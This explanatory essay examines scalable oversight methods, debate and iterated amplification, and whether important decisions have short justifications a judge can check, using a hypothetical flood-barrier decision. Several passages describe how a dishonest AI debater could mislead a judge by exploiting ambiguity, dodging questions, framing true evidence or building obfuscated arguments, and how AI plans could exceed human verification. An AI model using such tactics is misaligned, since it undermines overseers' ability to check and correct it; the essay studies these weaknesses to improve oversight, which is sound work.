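# Whether important decisions have short justifications that a judge can check

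## What a short, checkable justification is

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that do a task better than their supervisors. A city official who could not design a transit network will also have trouble telling a good design from one that only looks good, and long programs and research papers are hard to judge for the same reason. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed two methods for such cases. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge. In decomposition, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, which AI systems answer. In both methods, the person judges something much smaller than the original question.

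Methods like debate only work if each important answer has a short chain of steps that a person can check, and it is far from obvious that decisions about policy, strategy or safety have one. This doubt dates back to when the methods were first proposed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which set out a related approach, asked whether debate would work beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

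### How debate and decomposition work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge follows the exchange and picks the winner. The judge knows less than the debaters and is either a person or, because human time is expensive, a model that imitates a person's verdicts.

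"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can't think of another statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. A judge who stopped early could be misled. After Bob's first move, Bali looks obviously right to someone who has forgotten about passports, and after Alice's objection, Alaska looks right to someone who has never heard of expedited service. The debaters leave out a great deal, such as the beaches and the weather in February, because they follow a single line of objections.

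Developers would train the systems on many such games. The hope that honesty will become the winning strategy rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical question to test in each setting. After training, users can take the opening answer without a debate.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a form of decomposition called iterated amplification. A person breaks a question into useful subquestions, gives them to copies of the AI system, and combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats. At first the system answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help from it. The system learns to copy those simple answers, which the person can then use to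 answer slightly harder questions. The system learns those answers too, and gradually becomes able to answer a wider range of questions.

This idea rests on the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that hard thinking can be done through many small, separate pieces of work, each with little context. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that decomposition ends in subtasks that a person can solve in a manageable time, much as debate ends in a claim that a person can easily verify.

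So both methods ultimately depend on human judgement. If the judge misreads the last statement of a debate, the wrong side wins and training rewards whatever it did to win. If a person answers a small question badly, or combines good answers badly, the mistake becomes training data for the harder questions that build on it. The theory mostly assumes that these errors don't happen. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns a yes or no to any question, and they note that all earlier theoretical work on debate did the same. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that some subtasks of a fuzzy task (one without clear criteria of success) will themselves be fuzzy, and that experts will keep disagreeing about them.

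The evidence so far doesn't settle the question. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and used a hand-written program to split each problem into parts. They said these experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges, but its effect on weaker AI judges ranged from clear improvement to a loss of accuracy. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI lab using such protocols in production.

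### Justification, checkable, compact

A *justification* is a set of reasons that someone gives a judge for accepting an answer or decision, whether or not anyone used those reasons to reach it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a language model's explanation of its answer need not describe how the model reached that answer. They propose checking the content of the explanation anyway, and call this "verifiability without transparency". Similarly, in amplification, a system trained on a person's way of splitting a question may end up solving it in a different way.

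A justification is *checkable* if the judge can assess each of its steps correctly without trusting the person or system that offers it. The judge doesn't need to understand everything in it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to whether the free functor is unique. They agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Someone who has no idea what a functor is can still see that the free functor must be unique if those three claims are true. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and wondered whether people are good at checking sentences full of unfamiliar words.

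Zhang and colleagues add that a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the AI system responds. A question that only clarifies something may guide later checks, but it gives the judge no reason to accept the claim.

A justification is *compact* if it is short enough that someone can find any flaw in it, given the judge's time and the debaters' computing power. Page count alone doesn't determine whether a justification is compact.

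- Zhang and colleagues consider an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. Each requirement is trivial to check against the records. But suppose there are 300 of them and the schedule breaks just one. An organizer with time for ten random checks will miss the conflict 29 times out of 30.
- Li and colleagues consider a claim that holds if most published papers in a field support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If in fact fewer than half do, then at least a quarter of the papers on her list don't belong there, so one random pick exposes her with a chance of at least 1/4. Ten picks miss only about 6% of the time, whether the field has ninety papers or nine thousand.

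Ten checks nearly settle the dispute about the papers but resolve little of the one about the schedule, even though the pile of papers is far bigger than the schedule. Someone still has to judge whether each paper picked is correct and supports the claim, which may be hard and is again a question of checkability. The definition includes the debaters' computing power because a debater has to find a flaw before pointing to it, and in what researchers call an obfuscated argument, neither side can find the flaw.

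Extra checks also give reviewers more chances to reject a true claim by mistake, because the protocol of Zhang and colleagues rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim's guaranteed chance of surviving is about 82% with ten checks and 36% with fifty. Zhang and colleagues therefore set two targets: the review should accept a false claim with probability at most δ, and a true claim from an honest system with probability at least 1 − γ. The second target is needed because a judge could meet the first by rejecting every claim.

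### Four grounds for accepting an answer

Mathematics has the clearest example. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The conjecture states, roughly, that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is enough (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which in practice means by computer.

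Hardly anyone understood the proof. The day after its release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that nearly all the results OpenAI had published with it had apparently not yet been understood by any human. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, told him the paper was impossible to read without AI help. This has no bearing on whether the theorem is true, because a program can check the steps without understanding the subject.

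Such a proof can also be very long for a person to read but short for a computer to check. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second, without sleep, would need more than six months to finish it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds and another in about 28 minutes.

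The remaining job for people is to check that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and setting all three numbers to 0 gives a counterexample. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes people little work, because it is a few lines long and, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted it. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, by contrast, currently needs over 10,000 lines of new definitions.

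Outside mathematics people usually accept answers on other grounds, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A checkable justification is different from an *explanation of how the answer was reached*. A Lean proof, for example, doesn't include such an explanation. An explanation can be sincere and still give the judge nothing to check, as when a doctor says that the patient just looked ill. It can also be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which the reasoning that language models wrote out left out factors that had biased their answers.

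Another is an *argument built for the judge*, which debate produces. The debaters choose each statement for its effect on the judge. This helps when it exposes the weakest point of the other side's case, but it's also a risk, and not only because debaters may lie. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even when a debate reaches the right verdict from accurate reports, the framing of true evidence can still steer how the judge interprets it.

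A judge can also rely on a *track record*, the history of a source's past answers compared with known outcomes. The judge checks no steps and trusts the new answer because the old ones turned out well. This requires old cases that resemble the new one and outcomes that arrive soon enough to be useful. Christiano and colleagues note that in transit system design, each new data point comes with a ten-year delay.

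### The flood barrier

Suppose a coastal city has to decide whether to build a flood barrier across its harbour. An AI system has read every survey and run more simulations than the city's staff could follow, and it recommends building. The council has three weeks to decide and no hydrologists among its members. (The city is invented.)

Part of the decision is a forecast of how far the sea will rise and how often severe storms will come. The council can check the tide records and the arithmetic now, but it won't learn whether the forecast was accurate until decades after it has spent the money.

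A decision can rest partly on expertise. An engineer who has worked on foundations along this shore for thirty years thinks the ground on the east side won't carry the load, even though the borehole samples look fine. When asked why, the engineer says it feels like the site of an earlier job that went badly. This feeling may be tacit knowledge, which a person uses reliably but can't fully state, or it may come from one bad memory.

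The decision also involves strategy, because the barrier has to suit the city as it develops over fifty years. The port might move away. A barrier might draw new housing onto the low land behind it, so that a later failure does more damage than the floods the barrier was meant to stop. The right choice depends on how developers, residents and future councils respond.

The decision also depends on values. Any line across the harbour leaves some homes outside it, and the council has to decide whose homes to protect and how much to pay for it. Zhang and colleagues' model covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and "the city should protect the old fishing quarter first" may not be one. Christiano and colleagues face the same problem in their example, a comparison of two transit designs. They split the comparison into usefulness, cost and risks, but note that combining the answers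 requires value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable. They hoped the AI system would learn these judgements from the person combining the answers.

The system can give hundreds of reasons for or against the barrier, but it is unclear whether any would be enough for a council that doesn't trust the system. The councillors would have to be able to assess each step for themselves, and the justification would have to be short enough for someone to find any flaw within the three weeks. A bad recommendation would then probably fail, and a good one would probably pass.

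## The case that important decisions can be argued step by step

Optimists about debate accept that the full case for something like the flood barrier may be enormous, but they think the judge doesn't have to read it. They argue that two debaters who disagree about building the barrier must also disagree about something narrower, such as the height of the worst flood or the strength of the ground, so they can argue about that alone.

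### One path through a large argument

Irving and colleagues picture the complete argument as a tree. The answer is at the top, the claims that support it are below, and each of those rests on further claims. "Long arguments are usually long only because they cover many different arguments and subarguments," they write. A debate follows one path down the tree. At each level, Alice lists the claims that her last claim rests on, and Bob either disputes one of them or denies that together they are enough to support it. The debate ends when they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

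Suppose an argument forms a tree ten levels deep, in which every claim rests on three others. The tree has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 end points, and a person checking one per minute would need almost six months of full-time work. The judge of a debate follows a single path of ten steps and sees thirty short claims. An eleventh level would triple the number of end points but add only one step to the debate.

A path chosen at random would be nearly useless to the judge, because if one end point is false, the path has one chance in 59,049 of reaching it. The judge can learn from the debaters' path because a debater trying to win chose it. If Bob knows where Alice's argument fails, he will steer toward that point, and if he ends at a claim that turns out to be true, he probably had no better objection. This inference depends heavily on Bob's skill. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which called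 for experiments on debate with human participants, concedes that answers will get worse if debaters are bad at predicting which lines of argument will win. In a long enough argument, even a skilled debater may not find the flaw.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give a small example in *Writeup*, a report on debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The debater splits the nine into five up to 10 and four above it, and the honest debater disputes the five. The dishonest one then claims that there are two primes from 6 to 10, and the judge can see that 7 is the only one. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion would take about thirty rounds.

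Even in this example, a dishonest debater can exploit an ambiguity. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, two is the right count, but the total counts 5 twice. The debater can switch between including and excluding 5, depending on which claim is under attack. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem constantly in debates about physics, where a phrase like "the iceberg's displacement" had several reasonable meanings. Their remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has been argued since, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

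Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are roughly the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports one experiment, on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two AI debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. The liar had to name the false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. This setup favours debate because neither side could misreport a pixel.

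When Barnes and colleagues let human debaters argue in free text, the dishonest one dodged questions and changed the subject, and the debates didn't work reliably even with motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The later rules force the debate to narrow. Each side makes an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, each objects to the other's argument, and the next round is about one of those objections. The aim, not a measured result, was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

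### A code review that ends in one fact

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how the narrowing might work on a realistic task. One AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it, in front of a judge who hasn't studied the code.

1. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
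2. The coder traces the function through that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program relies on), and claims that the library doesn't behave that way.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

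The judge can now look up the version number. Without this kind of narrowing, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

The example is hypothetical, and it works so well partly because it is about software, where looking up a publicly available fact can settle a dispute. But if the reviewer is wrong about the version, the judge learns only that one objection fails. To accept the whole change, the judge must still assume that the reviewer raised the best objection available.

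The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes debates in which debaters support their factual claims with evidence the judge can inspect, such as a scientific paper or code to run.

### Whether ordinary thinking already works this way

The person has to do more in decomposition than in debate, because they have to come up with the steps as well as check them. According to the factored cognition hypothesis, this is possible even for hard problems. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on the idea, starts with the questions that a person with a computer can answer in fifteen minutes. It then supposes that the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If every copy can delegate to 100 more copies, the person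 and their copies, 10,101 in all, can do about 2,500 hours of work, more than one employee does in a year, without any of them working for more than fifteen minutes. Ought leaves open which tasks, if any, would remain out of reach however many times this was repeated.

Supporters of the hypothesis think that people already reason step by step on their own. Someone who multiplies 23 by 14 in their head works out 23 times 10 and 23 times 4, then adds 230 and 92. Someone deciding whether to move to another city asks about the rent, the commute and the schools. Both split a hard question into easier ones with short answers. Short answers are important because people can only keep a few things in mind at once. A chess player may spend an hour on a move and conclude that it loses the queen, and can then use that conclusion without remembering the analysis behind it.

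The case is weakest on where the questions come from. People often find the right question only after answering several wrong ones, and what they learn changes what they ask next. A person with fifteen minutes and a stack of short answers may never find the right question. If finding the questions takes most of the effort, splitting up the rest doesn't help much.

Debate avoids part of this problem. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained how it differs from amplification in a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a post by Abram Demski. Amplification requires a person to split any question they can't answer directly, and then combine the answers correctly. In debate, a suitable tree of steps only has to exist and be something the debaters can find. The judge must be able to verify each end point, and each step above it assuming the answers below are right, and must never accept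 a wrong answer when those answers are right. The human needs much less skill for this, since plenty of people can follow a proof they could never have found, but the AI systems need more.

### The argument from institutions

Courts, engineering reviews and scientific journals already require reasons from people who often reached their views by hunch. A judge may sense how a case should come out on first reading it, but still has to write an opinion that a higher court can overturn. An engineer can sketch a bridge by feel, but reviewers want to see the load calculations. A journal can publish a chemist's idea regardless of how it arose, as long as the experiment supports it. If a justification doesn't have to describe how anyone reached the answer, a decision that began as intuition may still have one. Critics doubt this for the decisions of exceptional strategists and scientists.

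The cognitive scientist Mercier argues that producing arguments is fundamentally different from evaluating them, and that reasoning leads to better outcomes when people disagree more, because they then spend more of their effort on evaluating. *Alignment is social*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, draws on social institutions, which get self-interested people to behave acceptably through shared processes for deciding what is acceptable, without giving everyone the same preferences. The talk proposes training AI systems to give justifications that do well in social debate, and developing jury procedures.

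Irving and colleagues find legal argument an especially useful comparison because it involves experts explaining technical matters to judges and juries who know nothing about them. The comparison is loose because a lawyer has to argue for the client, while an AI debater can choose its answer and may agree with its opponent. Irving and colleagues also wanted to better understand when legal arguments reach the truth.

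The institutions are a mixed precedent. American criminal juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts. Engineering reviewers rely partly on track record, in the form of licences and safety margins learned from earlier failures. The institutions therefore make it plausible that people can find reasons for many decisions after the fact, but they are much weaker evidence that those reasons would be enough for a judge who trusted nobody involved.

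### Every question, or enough of them

The strong version of this position is that every question with a right answer has a short justification that a judge can check. The weak version is that enough of the important questions have one, and that the judge can usually tell when a question lacks one.

Shah's conditions, as written, cover every question, so they amount to the strong claim. Christiano and colleagues come closest to needing that claim in practice, because in amplification, a question that nobody can split well into subquestions undermines the harder answers that depend on it.

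Irving and colleagues need only the weak claim, because they don't expect debate to solve every problem. They want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and defends the admission. In the vacation example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. The right balance is hard to find. Debate is useless if pleading ignorance always wins. Alice might also plead ignorance on a question that has an answer, and Bob may not be able to prove that it has one.

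*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) requires even less. Its judges give probabilities instead of verdicts, so a judge who learns nothing from a debate can say 50%. Debate could then be useful without verifying every answer, provided that debaters can't make judges confidently wrong. Barnes and colleagues set aside questions where a debater has evidence that something happens but can't explain why. They dropped a question about slinkies because videos clearly showed what the toy does, but their debaters couldn't find a compelling explanation.

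The protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires each true answer to have at least one argument that still holds when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. It rejects a true answer that has no such argument. The researchers accept this because it makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

Demski relies on explaining why bad answers are bad, rather than why good answers are good. He assumes that whenever a proposal is bad, someone could explain to a person why, and that every bad objection also has a flaw someone could explain. Demski asks "what else would it mean to violate 'our values', after all?", but grants that the assumption isn't clearly true or false. It also wouldn't be enough by itself, because if a clever debater could always find a convincing reply to a good argument too, the judge couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones.

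The weak claim is much easier to believe, but it only helps if rejecting or postponing a decision is tolerable. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that over the long term inaction is usually a safe fallback, though not for a driver whose brakes have failed. The flood barrier is somewhere in between, because the council can postpone the vote but a storm could come in the meantime.

### The first layer of the flood barrier decision

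The recommendation to build might rest on six claims.

1. **The ground along the chosen line can carry the barrier.** This looks checkable. A dispute could narrow to one borehole and then to a laboratory's strength test on one sample. The engineer's bad feeling about the east side gives the council nothing to check until somebody turns it into a claim of that sort, for instance that there is soft clay between two of the boreholes.
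2. **No other plan protects as many homes for the same money.** Proving this would mean going through every possible plan, but disputing it is easy. Bob names a better plan and the council compares the two. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate like this needs only two moves if the judge can compare pairs of options, while amplification needs more layers of questions as the number of options grows.
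3. **The city can build it within the budget.** The council can check the sums, and it can look up what other barriers ended up costing. Whether those barriers are similar enough is harder to say.
4. **Without it, floods over the next fifty years would cost more than the barrier.** Here the halving trick from the prime numbers breaks down. Irving and colleagues note that it works only for simulations without chance. With random storms, a dishonest debater can pick the weather so that each year looks plausible while the fifty-year total is wildly unlikely, and Bob has no single wrong year to point to.
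5. **The barrier will still suit the city in fifty years.** The debaters can follow one line of this, such as whether developers will build on the low land behind the barrier. They will probably end at a guess about what people will do.
6. **The protection justifies leaving some homes outside.** The number of homes is a fact. The debaters could agree on it and still disagree about the claim.

Bob can also deny that the six claims together justify building. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater summarise how the evidence adds up and let the opponent challenge any part of it. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine as simply as by addition, but that it's unclear whether it works in general. The considerations here can't simply be added, because the amount of new housing on the low land, part of the fifth claim, changes what the barrier is worth. A debate that examined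 only the ground, or only the budget, could lead to a bad decision even if the claim it ended on was true.

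## The case that important decisions rest on judgement no one can lay out

Some of the most serious doubts about debate come from people who were developing it. In December 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano wrote in *Debate update* that they believed many important decisions lack arguments "small or robust enough to verify". An argument is small enough if a search would find even a single flaw. It is robust enough if it would take many flaws to make it wrong, since a few random checks would probably find one of them. The claim about two thirds of a field's papers is robust in this sense, unlike the conference schedule with its 300 requirements.

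Barnes and Christiano's evidence came from physics puzzles, so they believe this about important decisions but haven't shown it. Their belief came from a broader view that people or systems can know something in roughly two ways, by reasoning step by step or by learning from data and generalising. Debate checks only the first. They still thought it plausible that much of what an AI system knows has some argument, perhaps a very long one, whose every step a person could follow. But they no longer hoped that debaters could show such an argument to be sound by exploring small parts of it. So they disagree with the optimists mainly about whether the argument is short enough, and much less about whether it exists.

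### Being sure and being able to show it

According to Barnes and Christiano, experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson who checked every step. The main reason is that experts think in concepts the layperson doesn't have.

Suppose the engineer who distrusts the ground on the east side of the harbour could tell a colleague why in three claims: the ground there looks like an old river channel that has filled in, filled-in channels settle unevenly, and a barrier that settles unevenly jams its gates. The colleague understands at once, but a councillor has to ask what a filled-in channel looks like in a borehole sample, why these samples look fine anyway, and how uneven is too uneven. If each of the three claims needs five simpler ones behind it, and each of those needs five more,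 the argument has 75 claims at its lowest level.

Some of the 75 may not rest on anything simpler. The engineer may trust the idea of a filled-in channel because it has worked on site after site, without being able to derive it from principles the council already accepts.

A judge also has to be more certain of each step when an argument is long. In the physics debates, honest arguments contained around 30 claims when less than half written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to ask. Suppose an argument fails if any of 30 claims is false, and the doubts about them are independent. A judge who is 99% sure of each claim should then be only 74% sure of the conclusion. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would have to be about 99.65% sure of each claim.

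The council needs to follow only one path through the 75 claims if the engineer can tell where the other side's case goes wrong. But the engineer knows about river channels, and the case for building may rest on dozens of claims about load tables and average soil strengths, which the engineer has no particular feel for. The engineer can then be sure that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step to attack. Honest debaters got stuck this way in the 2020 experiments.

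Barnes and Christiano suggested two possible solutions. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without checking each case through debate.

Some correct answers may have no short justification. Irving, the debate proposal's first author, solved the board game Pentago by computer. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that board games usually have some structure a player can sense, and below it a huge amount of essentially random calculation that nobody can see without doing it. He trained fairly small neural networks to predict his stored results for the opening, and they did worse than he had expected. Solving the whole game takes something like 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. A computer can repeat them, but there may be no shorter explanation of why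 a certain move wins. The council can't do such a calculation for the flood barrier, because nobody knows the rules that determine what will happen over the next fifty years.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Philosophy has a more radical version of this doubt, which predates AI safety. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a friend's face among thousands of strangers but can't say how they do it.

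Witnesses can give the police a likeness of a face by choosing from a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Polanyi argued that they still can't say how they match the pictures to the face they remember. He was answering the objection that witnesses only lack the means to express what they know.

Polanyi's police example is more encouraging for debate than he intended. The investigators get a picture they can compare with a suspect, and they don't need to know how the witness recognises people. But they still have to trust the witness that the picture is right, and a checkable justification is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

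Sometimes an outsider can supply the reasons that a skilled person lacks. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out the rule by which cyclists keep their balance. They steer into the fall along a curve, and for a given angle of lean, the curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and knowing it isn't enough to ride a bicycle. But it does explain why the bicycle stays up, and a physicist can check it. So even when an expert can't explain a judgement, someone else may be able to justify it.

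The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, made this case about expertise. In *Mind Over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of learning a skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. Novices apply rules, while experts see that a situation resembles earlier ones and respond to it. When things go normally, experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions". Two years later, the brothers added an explanation based on neural networks, in which practice changes the connections between neurons rather than storing separate memories of past situations. If so, experts have no list of cases to consult when they try to explain their judgements. An engineer who mentions one earlier job that went badly may only be naming the case that comes to mind.

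Several critics think the Dreyfuses understated the role of deliberate thought in expertise. The philosopher Barbara Montero argues that experts at their best often plan, predict and monitor their actions. Both sides accept that strong chess players combine quick recognition with slow calculation. But Hubert Dreyfus held that calculation mostly reassures players about a move they have already seen and rarely leads to a better one, while Montero thinks it contributes much more. Wayne Christensen and colleagues propose that deliberate control mostly handles strategy, while automatic skill handles more of the execution. On their view, experts are more likely to have reasons they can state for large choices than for the small movements that carry them out, which would make the large choices easier for a council to check.

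The Dreyfuses limited their claim to familiar situations. They thought that in unfamiliar ones, experts either have no intuition or need to examine the one they have. A city might build a harbour barrier once in a century, so most of this decision falls outside the conditions in which they thought intuition works well. Assessing the ground is an exception, because foundation engineers do it often.

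Irving describes his own thinking much as the Dreyfuses describe an expert's. He told 80,000 Hours that when someone asks him a question, he sometimes guesses the answer "via crazy heuristics" and starts talking, and the details come out as though he had reasoned his way there. He thinks AI systems do this too, that it is intrinsic to how intelligence works, and that alignment methods have to work despite it. This is compatible with debate, but it makes a fluent justification poor evidence that an answer is right, because a person or system that can produce convincing reasons for a good guess can probably produce them for a bad one.

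### Ramanujan and the hidden steps

Rohin Shah gave a well-known version of the objection on a podcast about AI alignment. He said that people like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan could hear a very hard problem and immediately have the answer. Ramanujan explained that he asked himself what the answer should be, saw that it should be a continued fraction (a fraction nested inside a fraction, and so on), and asked himself which one. Shah thought such flashes of insight would be the hard cases for factored cognition.

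In 1914, the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis read Ramanujan a puzzle from a magazine. A street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The goal is to find the house for which the numbers of the houses to its left add up to the same total as the numbers of the houses to its right. Ramanujan dictated a continued fraction that gives the solutions for streets of every length. Between 50 and 500, the answer is house 204 in a street of 288.

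Anyone with a calculator can check the answer, because the numbers from 1 to 203 and the numbers from 205 to 288 both add up to 20,706. The example is therefore a much bigger problem for decomposition than for debate. Someone who has to split the puzzle into useful subquestions may need to think of continued fractions, but a judge can check the answer by adding. Even a genius's answers need checking, since some of Ramanujan's early claims about prime numbers were false. But few important decisions resemble the puzzle. If a gifted planner concludes by intuition that the port will move away within thirty years, the council has no similar calculation with which to check the claim.

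Harth, in *Intuition*, a post about factored cognition, replies that people say "intuition" when they can't explain a result afterwards, and that the word doesn't refer to a special way of thinking. Someone who catches a ball has no access to how their brain worked out where it would land. Someone who sees a simple multiplication just has the answer. And someone may feel at once that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. From then on they will point to the proof and stop talking about intuition, even though the proof can't be why they first believed the conjecture.

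If there is only one way of thinking, then all thinking is like intuition, because people are aware of the results their brains produce but of almost none of the steps. Harth thinks this is closer to bad news than good news for factored cognition. He calls the computations that a brain can run without conscious involvement "primitives", a term he takes from another researcher. Most people have a primitive for small multiplications. A chess professional has many that turn a position into a sense of how promising it is, and Ramanujan had one that gave him possible solutions to a whole class of problems.

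Decomposition can't split a primitive, so it must rely on the primitives people already have or help them form new ones. Forming new ones seems to take talent and a great deal of experience. Harth doubts that the popular figure of 10,000 hours is literally true, but says that anything in that range is impossible in Ought's scenario, where nobody gets more than fifteen minutes of practice, however many copies share the work. A project could start with experts, but they couldn't form many new primitives while working on it.

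Unstated steps do no harm when the judge can take them too, so nobody in a debate needs to explain how they know that eight times five is forty. The problem is steps that only the expert can take, such as looking at a tray of soil and seeing an old river channel. Harth's argument therefore makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it doesn't make his kind of knowledge easier to pass on.

### A report can't speak up later

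A related worry is that some knowledge may surface only when something prompts it. One sceptic of factored cognition pictures understanding as a huge number of small specialists, each inactive until its own cue appears. Take the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac. The rule has exceptions, but programmers get by with it because seeing a file path or code for a graphical interface reminds them that it might not hold. A programmer who had to write down everything they knew about the rule would probably forget some of the exceptions, but would still notice them when they came up.

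Someone in a meeting may say nothing for most of an hour, then speak up when a colleague suggests an idea that they tried last week and that didn't work. In factored cognition, the sceptic says, each person presents a report and leaves the room, so they can't add something important that occurs to them only when they hear what others say later.

Suppose the engineer answers a subquestion about whether the east side can carry the barrier, then goes home. A week later, someone working on a different subquestion decides to save money by storing 40,000 tonnes of rock on the east bank during construction. The engineer would have objected immediately, but nobody asks because nobody else knows the rock might be a problem.

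Debate is less exposed to this problem because both debaters stay until the end and can object to whatever comes up. Decomposition could send each new plan back to everyone who had worked on an earlier part, but each person would then need to understand much more of the whole, and the method was meant to divide work into small pieces that need little context. The sceptic was only cautiously pessimistic and accepted that factored cognition might work anyway.

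### Plans that depend on facts people don't know

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more drastic conclusion in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The list appears on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can become far smarter than people.

Point 29 is that people cannot tell just by examining an AGI's output whether its effects will be good, because those effects depend on the real world, a huge domain that people only partly know.

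Point 30 is about what Yudkowsky calls pivotal acts, which are large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people can't already carry out such an act, an AI's plan for it will depend on things the AI has figured out about the world and people haven't, so people can't work out all the plan's results from their own knowledge. An AI whose plans and their effects people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than people in that area. Yudkowsky concludes that no pivotal output exists that people could check and, only after checking, safely use to save the world.

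Later in the list, Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study a correct drawing and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they don't know.

A defender of debate could answer that someone might teach a thirteenth-century judge how an air conditioner works. The judge already knows that wet skin feels cold in the wind. From there the judge could learn that a liquid takes up heat when it evaporates, and then that a machine can evaporate a liquid indoors and turn it back into a liquid outside. Each step is small, and the judge could test some of them at home. It is much less clear that anyone could get through an explanation of a plan built on a hundred such discoveries.

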